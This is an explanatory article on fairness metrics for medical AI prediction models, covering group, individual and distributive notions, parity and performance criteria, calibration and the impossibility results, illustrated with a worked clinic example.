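# Group, individual and distributive fairness metrics for medical AI, and where they overlap

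## The three notions and where they come from

Fairness metrics for medical AI measure whether a model disadvantages some patients, as individuals or as members of a group. Most of these models are clinical prediction models, which use patient data such as age, blood results or an X-ray to estimate the probability that a patient has a disease now or will have a medical event later. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness metrics, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Many of the metrics come from computer science, where people often tested them on credit scoring or predictions of reoffending.

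*What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a review of fairness definitions in health, describes a well-known case from 2019 in which a commercial tool picked US patients for a program of extra care. The tool predicted each patient's future health-care costs as a stand-in for health needs. Health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score and enter the program.

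Any metric that would have detected this depends on an idea of fairness, and these ideas differ. In *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) sorted the metrics in 467 clinical studies under three such ideas: group fairness (equal model results between groups of patients), individual fairness (similar treatment for similar patients) and distributive fairness (just sharing of a limited good). They call the last "distribution fairness".

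### A worked example

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients to offer a place at a specialist clinic. For each patient, the model calculates a risk score, the probability that the patient has the disease. The hospital sets a threshold of 20% and flags every patient who scores at or above it.

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) mentions cardiovascular disease guidelines that tie treatment to fixed risk thresholds of 7.5% (intermediate) and 20% (high). Other thresholds have no clinical reasoning behind them, such as the 50% that one team used purely for demonstration when testing models for intensive care patients.

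The hospital wants to know whether its model is fair to two groups of patients, A and B, who differ in a sensitive attribute. That is a characteristic, such as sex, age or ethnicity, along which people check fairness. Each group has 1,000 patients. In group A 200 are ill, and in group B 100 are. Once the hospital knows who was really ill, it can sort everyone into a confusion table, which has four cells per group:

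| | Group A, ill | Group A, healthy | Group B, ill | Group B, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 100 | 900 |

A true positive is an ill patient with a flag, and a false positive is a healthy patient with one. A false negative is an ill patient whom the model missed, and a true negative is a healthy patient whom it rightly left alone. ("Healthy" only means free of this particular disease.) Most of the vocabulary of fairness metrics consists of ratios between these cells:

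| Term | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of the group that is truly ill | 200 of 1,000 = 20% | 100 of 1,000 = 10% |
| Sensitivity (also true positive rate, or recall) | Share of ill patients with a flag | 160 of 200 = 80% | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of healthy patients with a flag | 80 of 800 = 10% | 90 of 900 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who are truly ill | 160 of 240 = 67% | 80 of 170 = 47% |

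In both groups, the model catches four in five ill patients and wrongly flags one in ten healthy patients. But a flag is right two times out of three in group A and slightly less than half the time in group B. Someone could use this table to argue either that the model is fair or that it is unfair.

Calibration is one common term that the table can't illustrate. It means that risk scores agree with observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the patients who score 20% should have the disease. To check this, the hospital needs the scores themselves, but a confusion table shows only which side of the threshold each score fell on.

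### Three questions about the same model

A model satisfies group fairness if it gives equal results for group A and group B. "Results" can mean the share of patients flagged, the sensitivity, or the positive predictive value. Each choice yields a criterion, which is the condition to test (such as equal sensitivity), and a metric, which measures how far the model departs from that condition. The difference between A and B is 0 percentage points in sensitivity and about 20 percentage points in positive predictive value.

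A patient or their doctor is more likely to have individual fairness in mind, which means that patients with comparable health get comparable predictions. The confusion tables don't measure this. Suppose the model stopped flagging ten ill patients in group B and instead flagged ten ill patients in the same group whom it had missed, for no medical reason. Every number in both groups' tables would stay the same, but ten people would have lost a place at the clinic to others no sicker than they are. To notice this, someone has to look at individual records and decide beforehand what makes two patients comparable.

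Distributive fairness becomes an issue if the clinic has room for fewer than the 410 patients the model flags (240 in A and 170 in B). The clinic must then decide who should get the places for the sharing to be just. Even a perfect model would not settle this, because the answer depends on a principle for sharing. The clinic might aim for equal shares, or it might follow the maximin rule, under which the worst-off person or group should be as well off as possible. Distributive fairness also applies to other goods and other recipients. In federated learning, several hospitals train one model together without pooling their patients' data, and the good might be the finished model's accuracy at each hospital.

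Gao and colleagues call group criteria "oblivious" because anyone can compute them from the joint distribution of predictions, true outcomes and sensitive attribute alone. Individual criteria also need a similarity measure, which somebody has to choose. Distributive criteria, which Gao and colleagues don't discuss, require a decision about what the good is and who has a claim on it. These extra requirements probably partly explain why group metrics are so much more common. A hospital that has predictions, diagnoses and a column for sex can compute them in an afternoon.

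### From four categories to three

The three-way split can be traced fairly clearly to *SCALES*, in which Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh (2022) aimed to write any fairness principle as a constrained Markov decision process. This is a standard decision problem in which an agent chooses actions step by step to collect as much reward as it can while keeping certain costs under fixed limits. To see what they had to translate, they first sorted the existing principles into four categories.

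| Category in *SCALES* | Central idea | Examples that Balakrishnan and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Fair sharing of limited resources among several stakeholders | Maximin, from the philosopher John Rawls; equity theory, which rewards people in proportion to their contributions; the Pigou-Dalton principle, which prefers more equal allocations |
| Group | Equal probability of an outcome across groups defined by a sensitive attribute | Demographic parity, equalized odds |
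| Individual | Equal treatment of comparable individuals, usually by means of a similarity measure | Fairness through unawareness; luck egalitarianism, under which nobody should be worse off because of things beyond their control |
| Causality-based | A tolerable limit on the causal effect of a sensitive attribute on the outcome | Counterfactual fairness |

Distributive fairness fits naturally into a decision framework with several stakeholders, because each stakeholder has a payoff and someone must decide how to combine the payoffs. Checking only a diagnostic model's accuracy doesn't require this choice.

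The causality-based category overlaps with the others more than the list suggests. Balakrishnan and colleagues defined one version of individual fairness as a limit on the causal effect of the sensitive attribute on the decision, given a person's other attributes. Their corresponding version of group fairness sets the same limit without conditioning on those attributes.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also simulated a government deciding whom to give a health-care subsidy, where the cost of each subsidy depends partly on the citizen's gender. A policy that simply maximized total reward gave the subsidy to men almost every time and to women never. They then imposed five different fairness principles, one at a time. Limiting the effect of gender on the *benefit* each group received shrank the gap in benefits the most. It also made women more likely than men to get the subsidy and reduced total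 reward by about 20%, though that figure means little outside the simulation because the numbers are made up. The more interesting result is that several of the other policies treated the genders alike by refusing nearly everybody, which shows that a policy can satisfy a fairness principle and still help almost no one.

The Singapore team that wrote the 2025 review had earlier named only two types of metric, group-based and individual-based, in *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2023). They placed counterfactual fairness, the idea that a prediction should stay the same if only the patient's sensitive attribute were changed, under the individual type. For the 2025 review, Liu and colleagues drew on the *SCALES* categories and added distributive fairness as a third notion. The borrowing is visible in the wording, since in both papers individual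 fairness "encodes the notion that comparable individuals should be treated equally". They kept counterfactual criteria under individual fairness and did not include a causal category.

Under each notion they then listed families of metrics. Here is the map, with the number of papers that used each family:

| Notion (papers) | Family (papers) | What it compares | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group (435) | Parity (134) | Positive predictions across groups | Demographic parity, disparate impact |
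| | Performance (346) | Accuracy, sensitivity and the like, or calibration, across groups | Equal opportunity, equalized odds |
| | Rank (9) | How the scores order patients, across groups | Disparity in bipartite ranking |
| | Removal (7) | How far the sensitive attribute or a confounder is gone from the model | Unawareness, mutual information |
| Individual (20) | Similarity (8) | Predictions for similar patients | Fairness through awareness |
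| | Counterfactual (7) | Predictions for one patient before and after a change of attribute | Counterfactual fairness |
| Distributive (18) | Variance (13) | How evenly a quantity is spread over the participants | Variance or standard deviation of accuracy |
| | Reward (7) | What participants receive against what they put in | Reward by size of dataset |

Some criteria were dropped or moved after *SCALES*. Equity theory remains as the reward family, but maximin, the first example of distributive fairness in *SCALES*, has no family of its own. Causal criteria that concern a whole group have no obvious place either, since the only causal family is under individual fairness. Unawareness, the rule that a model must not use the sensitive attribute, moved from individual to group fairness.

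### How often researchers use each notion

Liu and colleagues searched five databases (MEDLINE, Web of Science, Embase, IEEE Xplore and the ACM library) for work published up to September 24, 2024, and found 11,133 unique papers. Pairs of reviewers screened them and excluded any that were not clinical, did not describe or quantify fairness or bias, were not research articles, were review articles, or were not in English. That left 467 papers. All of them relied on retrospective data, and 308 (66%) used only public datasets, so the counts describe what researchers do with existing records and provide very little evidence about how hospitals use models in practice.

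Group fairness appears in 435 of the 467 papers (93.1%), individual fairness in 20 (4.3%) and distributive fairness in 18 (3.9%). The counts add up to more than 467 because a paper that uses several notions is counted under each.

Of the 435 papers on group fairness, 346 used performance metrics and 134 used parity metrics. Since 63 used both, 417 used at least one. Only 14 papers looked at calibration, which is striking for a field whose models output probabilities. The rank and removal families have only 9 and 7 papers, so at least two of the 18 group papers that used neither performance nor parity metrics must have used metrics outside the map. The same is true of at least five of the 20 papers on individual fairness, because similarity and counterfactual metrics cover at most 15. The two distributive families total 20 across 18 papers, so some papers used both.

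*Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the review, applied the same three notions to 272 papers and counted 248 on group, 17 on individual and 13 on distributive fairness. The final version counted 187 more papers on group fairness, three more on individual fairness and five more on distributive fairness. The rank family shrank from 11 papers to 9 although the total grew by 195, so papers must have dropped out or changed category between versions. Assigning papers to categories takes judgment, and I would not rely on differences of two or three papers in the small families.

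The imbalance toward group metrics is hard to doubt. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies that tried to reduce bias in health-care algorithms, and all 35 measured success with group metrics. Its search terms included race and ethnicity, however, so studies that compare individuals without reference to any group were unlikely to be included. Liu and colleagues included a wider range of papers, 32 of which named no sensitive attribute, mostly because their notion of fairness did not require one. Even so, their figure for group fairness was still 93%.

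Liu and colleagues suggest that policymakers and managers favor group fairness because they think in terms of populations, while individual fairness is closer to the ethics of treating a patient. They also suspect that individual fairness is difficult to build into clinical models. The few papers on distributive fairness are mostly about data sharing and joint training between hospitals. Very little of this work deals with sharing physical goods such as vaccines, which most people would expect from the name.

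### Other ways to sort the metrics

Matos and colleagues counted the fairness metrics themselves. They searched PubMed, the ACM and IEEE libraries and two preprint servers for publications from January 2014 to October 2024. They screened 820 records and found 19 suitable reports, then found 23 more through citations. The 42 studies contained 63 distinct metrics. Of these, 61 were group metrics, and the other 2 were individual metrics for models that predict survival over time. Only 19 of the 63 were designed for health care.

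Matos and colleagues first sort metrics by whether they need outcome labels, meaning a record of who was truly ill, rather than by whether they concern groups or individuals. In the example above, counting the flagged patients (240 and 170) requires no labels, but calculating sensitivity, false positive rate or positive predictive value does. Of the 63 metrics, 48 need labels and 15 do not. Matos and colleagues consider label-based metrics justified if the labels represent the patients fairly, but prefer metrics that ignore labels if the labels reflect an injustice. Suppose doctors miss the disease more often in group B than in group A, so that more than 100 patients in B are really ill. The sensitivity of 80% would then describe only the patients whom doctors managed to diagnose, and the equality with group A might be false. The costs in the 2019 case were a label of this kind. The tool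 performed well overall when measured against that label, and its bias went unnoticed until after it was in use.

Besides their use of labels, the metrics differ in whether they use scores or flags. Thirty use scores, and 33 use flags and therefore depend on the threshold. Label-based metrics also differ in the type of performance they compare, such as calibration. Only one of the 63 measures clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model do patients more good than harm.

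The "61 of 63" figure broadly confirms "435 of 467", but the two figures count different things, and the reviews had different scopes. Matos and colleagues left out causal notions that require counterfactual predictions (estimates of what the model would predict if the patient's sensitive attribute were different), so the seven counterfactual papers in the other review have no counterpart in theirs. Their definition of a fairness metric also mentions only discrimination against individuals or groups defined by a sensitive attribute, which leaves little room for a metric of how evenly ten hospitals benefit from joint training. This definition partly explains why their list has no distributive metrics.

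Other reviews replace the distributive notion with a causal one. Gao and colleagues write that existing definitions mostly fall into group, individual and causal fairness. *SCALES* includes these three and distributive fairness, while the Singapore team leaves out the causal category. Gao and colleagues treat causal criteria separately because they can link a disparity to what produced it and because, unlike group and individual criteria, they need a causal model of how the sensitive attribute affects everything else. They concede that the approach is at an early stage in health, and mostly explain it with toy examples. Reviews therefore differ on whether counterfactual fairness counts as individual or causal, although the criterion itself is the same.

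## Parity criteria: equal rates of positive predictions

The simplest group metrics compare how often a model flags patients in each group.

### Demographic parity and the disparate impact ratio

A model satisfies demographic parity, also called statistical parity, if it flags the same share of patients in every group. For groups A and B of the worked example, the criterion is:

P(flag | A) = P(flag | B)

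Here P(flag | A) is the probability that the model flags a patient from group A. The model flags 240 of the 1,000 patients in group A and 170 of the 1,000 in group B. Researchers measure the departure from parity as a difference or as a ratio, known as the disparate impact ratio:

Parity difference = P(flag | A) − P(flag | B) = 24% − 17% = 7 percentage points

Disparate impact ratio = P(flag | B) / P(flag | A) = 17% / 24% = 0.71

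Parity is perfect when the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions is 0, or their ratio is 1. *Preparing for the bedside*, a study of a model that predicts postpartum depression, used both measures to compare White and non-White patients. The two measures can give different impressions when a model flags few patients. If it flagged 2% of one group and 1% of the other, the difference would be one percentage point but the ratio would be 0.5.

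The ratio also depends on whether it compares the shares of patients who are flagged or the shares who are not. The model leaves 76% of group A and 83% of group B unflagged, a ratio of 0.92, which looks much closer to parity than the 0.71 for flagged patients. When a flag gives a patient a place at a clinic, the flag is the benefit, so 0.71 is the relevant ratio. For a model that predicts death or readmission, it is less obvious which prediction is favorable.

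None of these formulas uses the true diagnosis, so a hospital can compute them on the first day of use, before anyone knows who was ill. For the same reason, a model could pick 24% of each group at random and get a perfect result.

The 2025 review by Liu and colleagues describes parity metrics as "focusing on predicted positive values", which could be mistaken for positive predictive value. Their examples, demographic parity and disparate impact, show that they mean positive predictions (flags). Calculating positive predictive value also requires the diagnosis.

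### The four-fifths rule

People often judge the disparate impact ratio by the four-fifths rule, which the review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes as an administrative screening test from US employment discrimination law. A model raises concern if the ratio between two groups' rates of favorable predictions falls outside a band of about 0.80 to 1.25 (1.25 is 1/0.80). The clinic's model, with a ratio of 0.71, would fail this test.

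The review reports that Lucas and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule to four algorithms that predict readmission within 30 days of colorectal cancer surgery, using the records of 112,077 patients. All four passed when comparing Black and White patients. They failed only for a mixed "Other" category, which made up less than 6% of the patients and may have included people whose race was recorded incorrectly. Yet false positive and false negative rates differed significantly between racial groups in every model, so a model can pass the four-fifths rule and still make unequal errors. The differences may have been small, since even a small difference can be statistically significant with so many patients.

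Passing or failing the four-fifths rule doesn't settle whether a practice has a disparate impact in law. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group. Matos and colleagues, citing Watkins and Chen, call the rule "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a summary of that law. A US employer whose hiring test falls below four-fifths can defend the test by showing that the job requires it. A smaller disparity can still count as adverse impact, for example if it is statistically significant and matters in practice. The rule was also written for job applicants, and hiring has no close equivalent to disease prevalence.

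### Why a perfect model fails

Every flag goes either to an ill patient or to a healthy one. The share of a group that the model flags is therefore:

P(flag) = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

The rate of positive predictions is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.24 for group A and 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.17 for group B. Sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in both groups, so the whole gap, (0.80 − 0.10) × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.07, comes from the difference in prevalence.

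A model that makes no errors flags exactly the ill patients, 20% of group A and 10% of group B. The difference grows to 10 percentage points and the ratio falls to 0.5, so the perfect model is further from parity than the flawed one. As long as error rates are equal in both groups, the parity gap grows as a model gets better at separating ill from healthy patients, and a model that flags people at random has no gap.

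To close the gap by raising group B from 17% to 24%, the hospital would have to flag 70 more people there. Only 20 ill patients in group B remain unflagged, so at least 50 of the new flags would go to healthy people. If the hospital started from the perfect model, it would have to flag 100 healthy people in group B, miss 100 ill people in group A, or do some of both.

Gao and colleagues say this is why health researchers seldom use parity. Multiple sclerosis, for example, is more common in women than in men, and forcing equal rates could prevent a model from learning a real association. "Seldom" may be too strong, though, since Liu and colleagues counted 134 papers with parity metrics, 71 of which used no performance metric alongside them.

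Matos and colleagues rate demographic parity and the disparate impact ratio "use with caution", the middle of their three levels of guidance. Their conditions are that the rate of flags matters in the context, the groups do not differ in risk, and the threshold is appropriate. They add that parity at one threshold does not guarantee parity at another. Mean score parity, which compares the average risk score in each group, needs no threshold, but they give it the same rating. If a model is well calibrated in each group, it violates mean score parity whenever prevalence differs, because each group's average score equals its prevalence. The averages here would be 20% and 10%.

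### When equal rates make clinical sense

Parity is most useful when there is good reason to think the groups have equal need. A gap in positive prediction rates must then come from something other than prevalence, such as the data, the model or the threshold.

Demographic parity also helps when the recorded diagnoses are unreliable. *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, a study that built a survival model with fairness in mind, recommends it for data with known historical biases or outcomes of doubtful objectivity. If doctors miss the disease more often in group B, a model trained on their diagnoses would learn to give group B lower scores, and the gap in flag rates would be visible even if sensitivity looked equal. Matos and colleagues think that this kind of metric might have exposed the problem with the cost label in the 2019 case before the tool went into use. But the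 gap looks the same whether group B is underdiagnosed or healthier, so the hospital needs separate evidence of need.

A third use is access to a service. Liu and colleagues give the example of liver transplants, where medical urgency should decide who gets an organ and socioeconomic status should not. They see equal decision rates as the natural criterion there. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score of how urgently a patient needs a new liver, is known to lower women's chance of a transplant. It relies partly on creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Women usually have less creatinine than men, but the score applies the same reference standard to both, so it underestimates kidney trouble in women.

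Researchers can also use statistical parity to compare models. Gao and colleagues describe a study of patients with heart failure in which researchers checked whether models were equally likely to rate patients from different ethnic and racial groups as at high risk of a long stay or death in hospital. The rates differed, particularly in models without data on patients' social circumstances. Adding those data reduced the gap without making the models less accurate.

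### Conditional statistical parity

Conditional statistical parity allows the rates to differ if a legitimate factor explains the difference. The hospital first sorts patients by that factor, here called Z, and then requires equal rates at each of its values z:

P(flag | Z = z, A) = P(flag | Z = z, B)

Suppose that the clinic's disease is more common in people with diabetes, and that 400 patients in group A have diabetes but only 200 in group B. The same 410 flags could then be spread like this:

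| | Flagged in group A | Flagged in group B |
|---|---|---|
| With diabetes | 180 of 400 = 45% | 90 of 200 = 45% |
| Without diabetes | 60 of 600 = 10% | 80 of 800 = 10% |
| All patients | 240 of 1,000 = 24% | 170 of 1,000 = 17% |

The model fails demographic parity but satisfies conditional parity exactly. Group A gets more flags only because more of its members have diabetes. The formula still doesn't use diagnoses of the disease the model predicts, but it does require accurate diabetes records.

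The result depends on which factors count as legitimate. If group A has more diabetes because its members had worse preventive care, some people would not accept diabetes as a justification for a gap in another decision. A factor can also hide the bias that the metric should detect. If a hospital compared women and men with the same MELD score, their transplant rates might well match, but the women would on average be sicker than the men. Each added factor also splits the patients into smaller subsets. With enough factors, the comparison is between a handful of similar patients, which is close to individual fairness, and the rates become too noisy to interpret.

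Matos and colleagues give conditional parity their most favorable rating, "recommend", if nobody expects the legitimate factor to interact with the sensitive attribute. In the example, this means that diabetes should not raise the risk much more in one group than in the other. If it did, an accurate model would flag diabetic patients at different rates in A and B, and the original problem would recur among diabetic patients. They also note that the metric fits EU non-discrimination law, but that researchers apply it inconsistently when they condition on several categories.

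They suggest using it even where the diagnosis is reliable. Their example is a model that helps decide which men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a blood marker) should have a biopsy. The biopsy result is a reliable label, so comparing errors between groups is justified. But if known risk factors can't explain a difference in referral rates, there may be an important risk factor that no one has considered, or a bias in which men entered the data.

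### Leaving the attribute out

The best-known removal criterion is unawareness, which Liu and colleagues call "blindness". It is a yes-or-no condition on the model's inputs and does not directly constrain its predictions.

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* reports growing scrutiny of race as a predictor because of evidence that its use may introduce or worsen health inequities. *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* gives three reasons for omitting race: including it may reinforce racial profiling, evidence for biological differences between races is weak, and doctors may mistake an inequity for a fixed fact. Most models of cardiovascular risk leave race out. The same study also gives the counterargument that developers can hardly correct a racial bias in the data if they ignore race.

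Gao and colleagues list three reasons why unawareness fails in medicine. Some sensitive attributes, such as age for sepsis, are important predictors. Other inputs can reveal the missing attribute, and models have inferred race from medical images alone. Finally, the quality of the other inputs can differ between groups. Family history matters a great deal for cancer risk, but records of it are less reliable for Black patients, so a model needs race as an input to give family history the right weight. One team found that a model for colorectal cancer performed significantly better with race than without it.

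In *The Impact of Race, Ethnicity, and Sex on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*, Ravindranath, Stein and colleagues (2025) used the records of 39,090 glaucoma patients from seven US eye centers to predict who would need incisional surgery, which 17.1% did. They compared models built without sex, race and ethnicity, models built with them, and separate models for each group. They trained on 27,999 patients from five centers and tested on 3,499 held-out patients and on two external sets of 1,550 and 2,542. Matos and colleagues report that the parity gap between the sexes, where 0 means equal rates of positive predictions, was larger for the model without the sensitive attributes (0.134) than for the model with them (0.038).

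A parity gap alone can't show that the larger difference was wrong, since women and men might need surgery at different rates. But Ravindranath and colleagues also measured equalized odds, which requires equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates. On the internal test set, leaving the attributes out worsened equalized odds too, though it made the predictions more accurate. On the external sets, the models with the attributes were more accurate, and their fairness varied by sex and race. One hospital's result on whether to leave out an attribute may therefore not hold at another.

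### Measuring how much of the attribute remains

If other inputs can reveal the attribute, a stricter approach is to measure how much of it is left inside the model. Many models, neural networks in particular, first turn a patient's data into a list of numbers, called a representation, and compute the risk score from that list. Mutual information measures how much the representation R reveals about the group G:

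I(R; G) = Σ p(r, g) × log₂ [ p(r, g) / (p(r) × p(g)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of a representation r and a group g. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if r and g were unrelated. If they are unrelated, every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the total is 0. With two groups of equal size, the maximum is 1 bit, reached when the representation identifies the group with certainty.

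Zero mutual information between the representation R and group G guarantees demographic parity. If R is independent of G, any set of representations is equally common in groups A and B, including the set that leads to scores at or above the threshold. The model therefore flags the same share of each group at any threshold, provided both groups have the same one. Unawareness offers no such guarantee, because removing G from the inputs doesn't make R independent of G. Demographic parity doesn't guarantee zero mutual information, because a model can flag equal shares of both groups at one threshold even when G can be predicted almost perfectly from R.

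Representations are often too long to calculate the sum exactly. Liu and colleagues note that deep learning studies often check instead whether the model can predict the attribute. If a second model can't predict a patient's sex from the representation, that is encouraging, but it doesn't establish zero mutual information, because a better model might succeed.

The guarantee shares parity's main weakness of sometimes ruling out perfect predictions when illness rates differ between groups. In the worked example, 20% of A and 10% of B are ill, so the true diagnosis carries about 0.014 bits of information about the group. A model's predictions can't carry more information about the group than the representation they are based on, so no model can predict perfectly from a representation with less than 0.014 bits.

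## Performance criteria: equal errors, calibration and clinical benefit

A perfect model can fail demographic parity because that criterion does not use the true diagnosis. Performance criteria compare the model's flags with the diagnosis, so they distinguish correct flags from wrong ones. Each criterion measures a particular harm, and a model can rarely equalize all of these harms across groups.

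### Equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria that many medical studies now use. Equal opportunity, the weaker one, requires the same sensitivity in every group:

P(flag | ill, A) = P(flag | ill, B)

In their case study of credit, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. At the clinic, ill patients are the equivalent of people who would repay. They should get a place, and the harm is missed disease. If sensitivity were 80% in group A and 60% in group B, the model would miss 40 of B's 100 ill patients, rather than the 20 it would miss at A's sensitivity.

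Predictive equality requires the same false positive rate:

P(flag | healthy, A) = P(flag | healthy, B)

False positives lead to needless work-up, and the harm depends on what that work-up involves. An extra blood test is a nuisance, but an extra biopsy can cause bleeding or infection. Matos and colleagues describe a study by Yang and colleagues that predicted deaths and readmissions among intensive care patients. False positive rates were higher for patients who were older, Black, female, less educated or from poorer communities. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in risk. Older patients die more often, so a model gives them higher scores, and a larger share of those who survive will have scored above the threshold.

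Equalized odds, the stronger criterion from Hardt and colleagues, requires both equalities, so among patients with the same diagnosis, the chance of a flag must not depend on the group. The clinic's model satisfies this exactly, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups.

A perfect model satisfies equalized odds, but a useless one can too. If a model flags nobody, its sensitivity and false positive rate are 0% in every group, and if it flags everybody, both are 100%. A gap of zero between groups therefore means little unless the hospital also looks at the rates themselves.

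### Predictive parity

Predictive parity requires a flag to be equally reliable in every group:

P(ill | flag, A) = P(ill | flag, B)

This is equality of positive predictive value, which the clinic's model fails. Most flagged patients in group B don't have the disease. A doctor who knew this might take a flag in group B less seriously, which would be bad for the 80 people in that group who are ill.

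The gap between the groups follows from Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given illness into the probability of illness given a flag:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

Group A: (0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 66.7%

Group B: (0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.17 = 47.1%

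The two lines differ only in prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, the same error rates would give a positive predictive value of 7.5%.

Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are healthy, is slightly higher in group B (810 of 830, or 97.6%) than in group A (720 of 760, or 94.7%). A positive result, however, is much less reliable in group B.

### Calibration within groups

Calibration within groups requires each risk score to match the observed frequency of disease in every group separately:

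P(ill | score = s, A) = P(ill | score = s, B) = s

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker version of calibration, which requires patients with the same score to have the same rate of illness in each group but doesn't require that rate to match the score. If 20% of the patients with a 30% risk score are ill in each group, the model passes this test at that score, even though the score is too high for both groups.

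Poor calibration produces misleading risk estimates. Fixed treatment thresholds make this worse, because patients whose risk is underestimated may never reach the threshold. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh et al., 2025) gives the example of the Framingham Offspring Risk Score for type 2 diabetes, which overestimated risk for non-Hispanic White people and underestimated it for non-Hispanic Black people. In a preventive program with a fixed cutoff, some Black patients would miss help that healthier White patients received.

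Calibration and predictive parity sound alike, but a calibrated model can fail predictive parity. Suppose the clinic's model gives only four different scores:

| Risk score | Group A: patients | Group A: ill | Group B: patients | Group B: ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 128 | 30 | 24 |
| 40% | 80 | 32 | 140 | 56 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 200 | 20 |
| 0% | 360 | 0 | 630 | 0 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the 20% threshold produces the same confusion tables as before. But flagged patients mostly scored 80% in group A and 40% in group B, so a flag is less reliable in B.

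If the hospital raises the threshold to 50%, it flags only the patients who scored 80%. Positive predictive value is then 80% in both groups, so predictive parity holds. But sensitivity is 64% in group A and 24% in group B, and the false positive rates are 4% and 0.7%. Raising the threshold has reversed which criterion the model satisfies and which it violates, although no score has changed.

### Why the criteria conflict

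A dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, prompted much of the work on these conflicts. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's developer replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true. Because 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants in the data reoffended, a tool that satisfied predictive parity would have different error rates for the two groups.

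Chouldechova's equation is Bayes' rule rearranged:

False positive rate = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − positive predictive value) / positive predictive value] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different prevalence, they can't also have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate. The one useful exception is a model whose flags are all correct. Its false positive rate is zero whatever the prevalence, so it could find 70% of the ill patients in both groups and satisfy all three equalities.

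The hospital could still combine predictive parity with one equal error rate. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that predictive parity is compatible with equal opportunity, but that false positive rates then differ between groups. To raise group B's positive predictive value to 66.7% while keeping its sensitivity at 80%, the hospital would have to cut B's false positives from 90 to 40, which would give B a false positive rate of 4.4%, against 10% in group A. If B's false positive rate stayed at 10%, even finding all 100 ill patients would raise its positive predictive value only to 52.6%.

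Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration holds within each group.
- Ill patients have the same average score in both groups ("balance for the positive class").
- Healthy patients have the same average score in both groups ("balance for the negative class").

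All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal prevalence. A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of ill patients and y the average score of healthy patients, each the same in both groups. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the prevalence p, so:

x × p + y × (1 − p) = p, and therefore p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p must be the same too. The exception is x = 1 and y = 0, where the division is impossible because the model is perfect.

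In the table of scores, calibration holds but the two balance conditions fail. Ill patients have an average score of 59.6% in group A and 43.6% in group B, while healthy patients average 10.1% in group A and 6.3% in group B. An ill person in group B gets a lower score on average than an equally ill person in group A, even though no one has made a mistake.

The clinic's model is calibrated and also satisfies equalized odds at the 20% threshold, so the theorem's common summary, that calibration and equalized odds are incompatible, is slightly too strong. The model can't satisfy equalized odds at *every* threshold, because ill patients would then have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so the same average.

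Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal across groups. The results apply to any method of scoring risk, so doctors who estimate risk by judgment face the same conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend a way to resolve it.

### Can matching reconcile them?

Erman, Furendal and Möller, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, attribute the conflict to two background conditions, imperfect prediction and unequal prevalence (base rates). Prediction will remain imperfect for most diseases. Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, instead uses matching to change how equalized odds and predictive parity handle groups that differ. In matching, which is used to estimate causal effects, researchers pair people from different groups who are alike in other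 relevant respects and compare only the pairs.

In the diabetes example from the discussion of conditional parity, 400 patients in group A and 200 in group B have diabetes. If half of the patients with diabetes have the clinic's disease and nobody else does, prevalence is 20% in A and 10% in B. Matching the 200 patients with diabetes in B to 200 in A, and the 600 without diabetes in A to 600 in B, gives two groups of 800 patients, each with 100 who are ill. If the model's error rates stay the same, it flags 80 ill and 70 healthy patients in each matched group. Both groups then have a sensitivity of 80%, a false positive rate of 10% and a positive predictive value of 53%.

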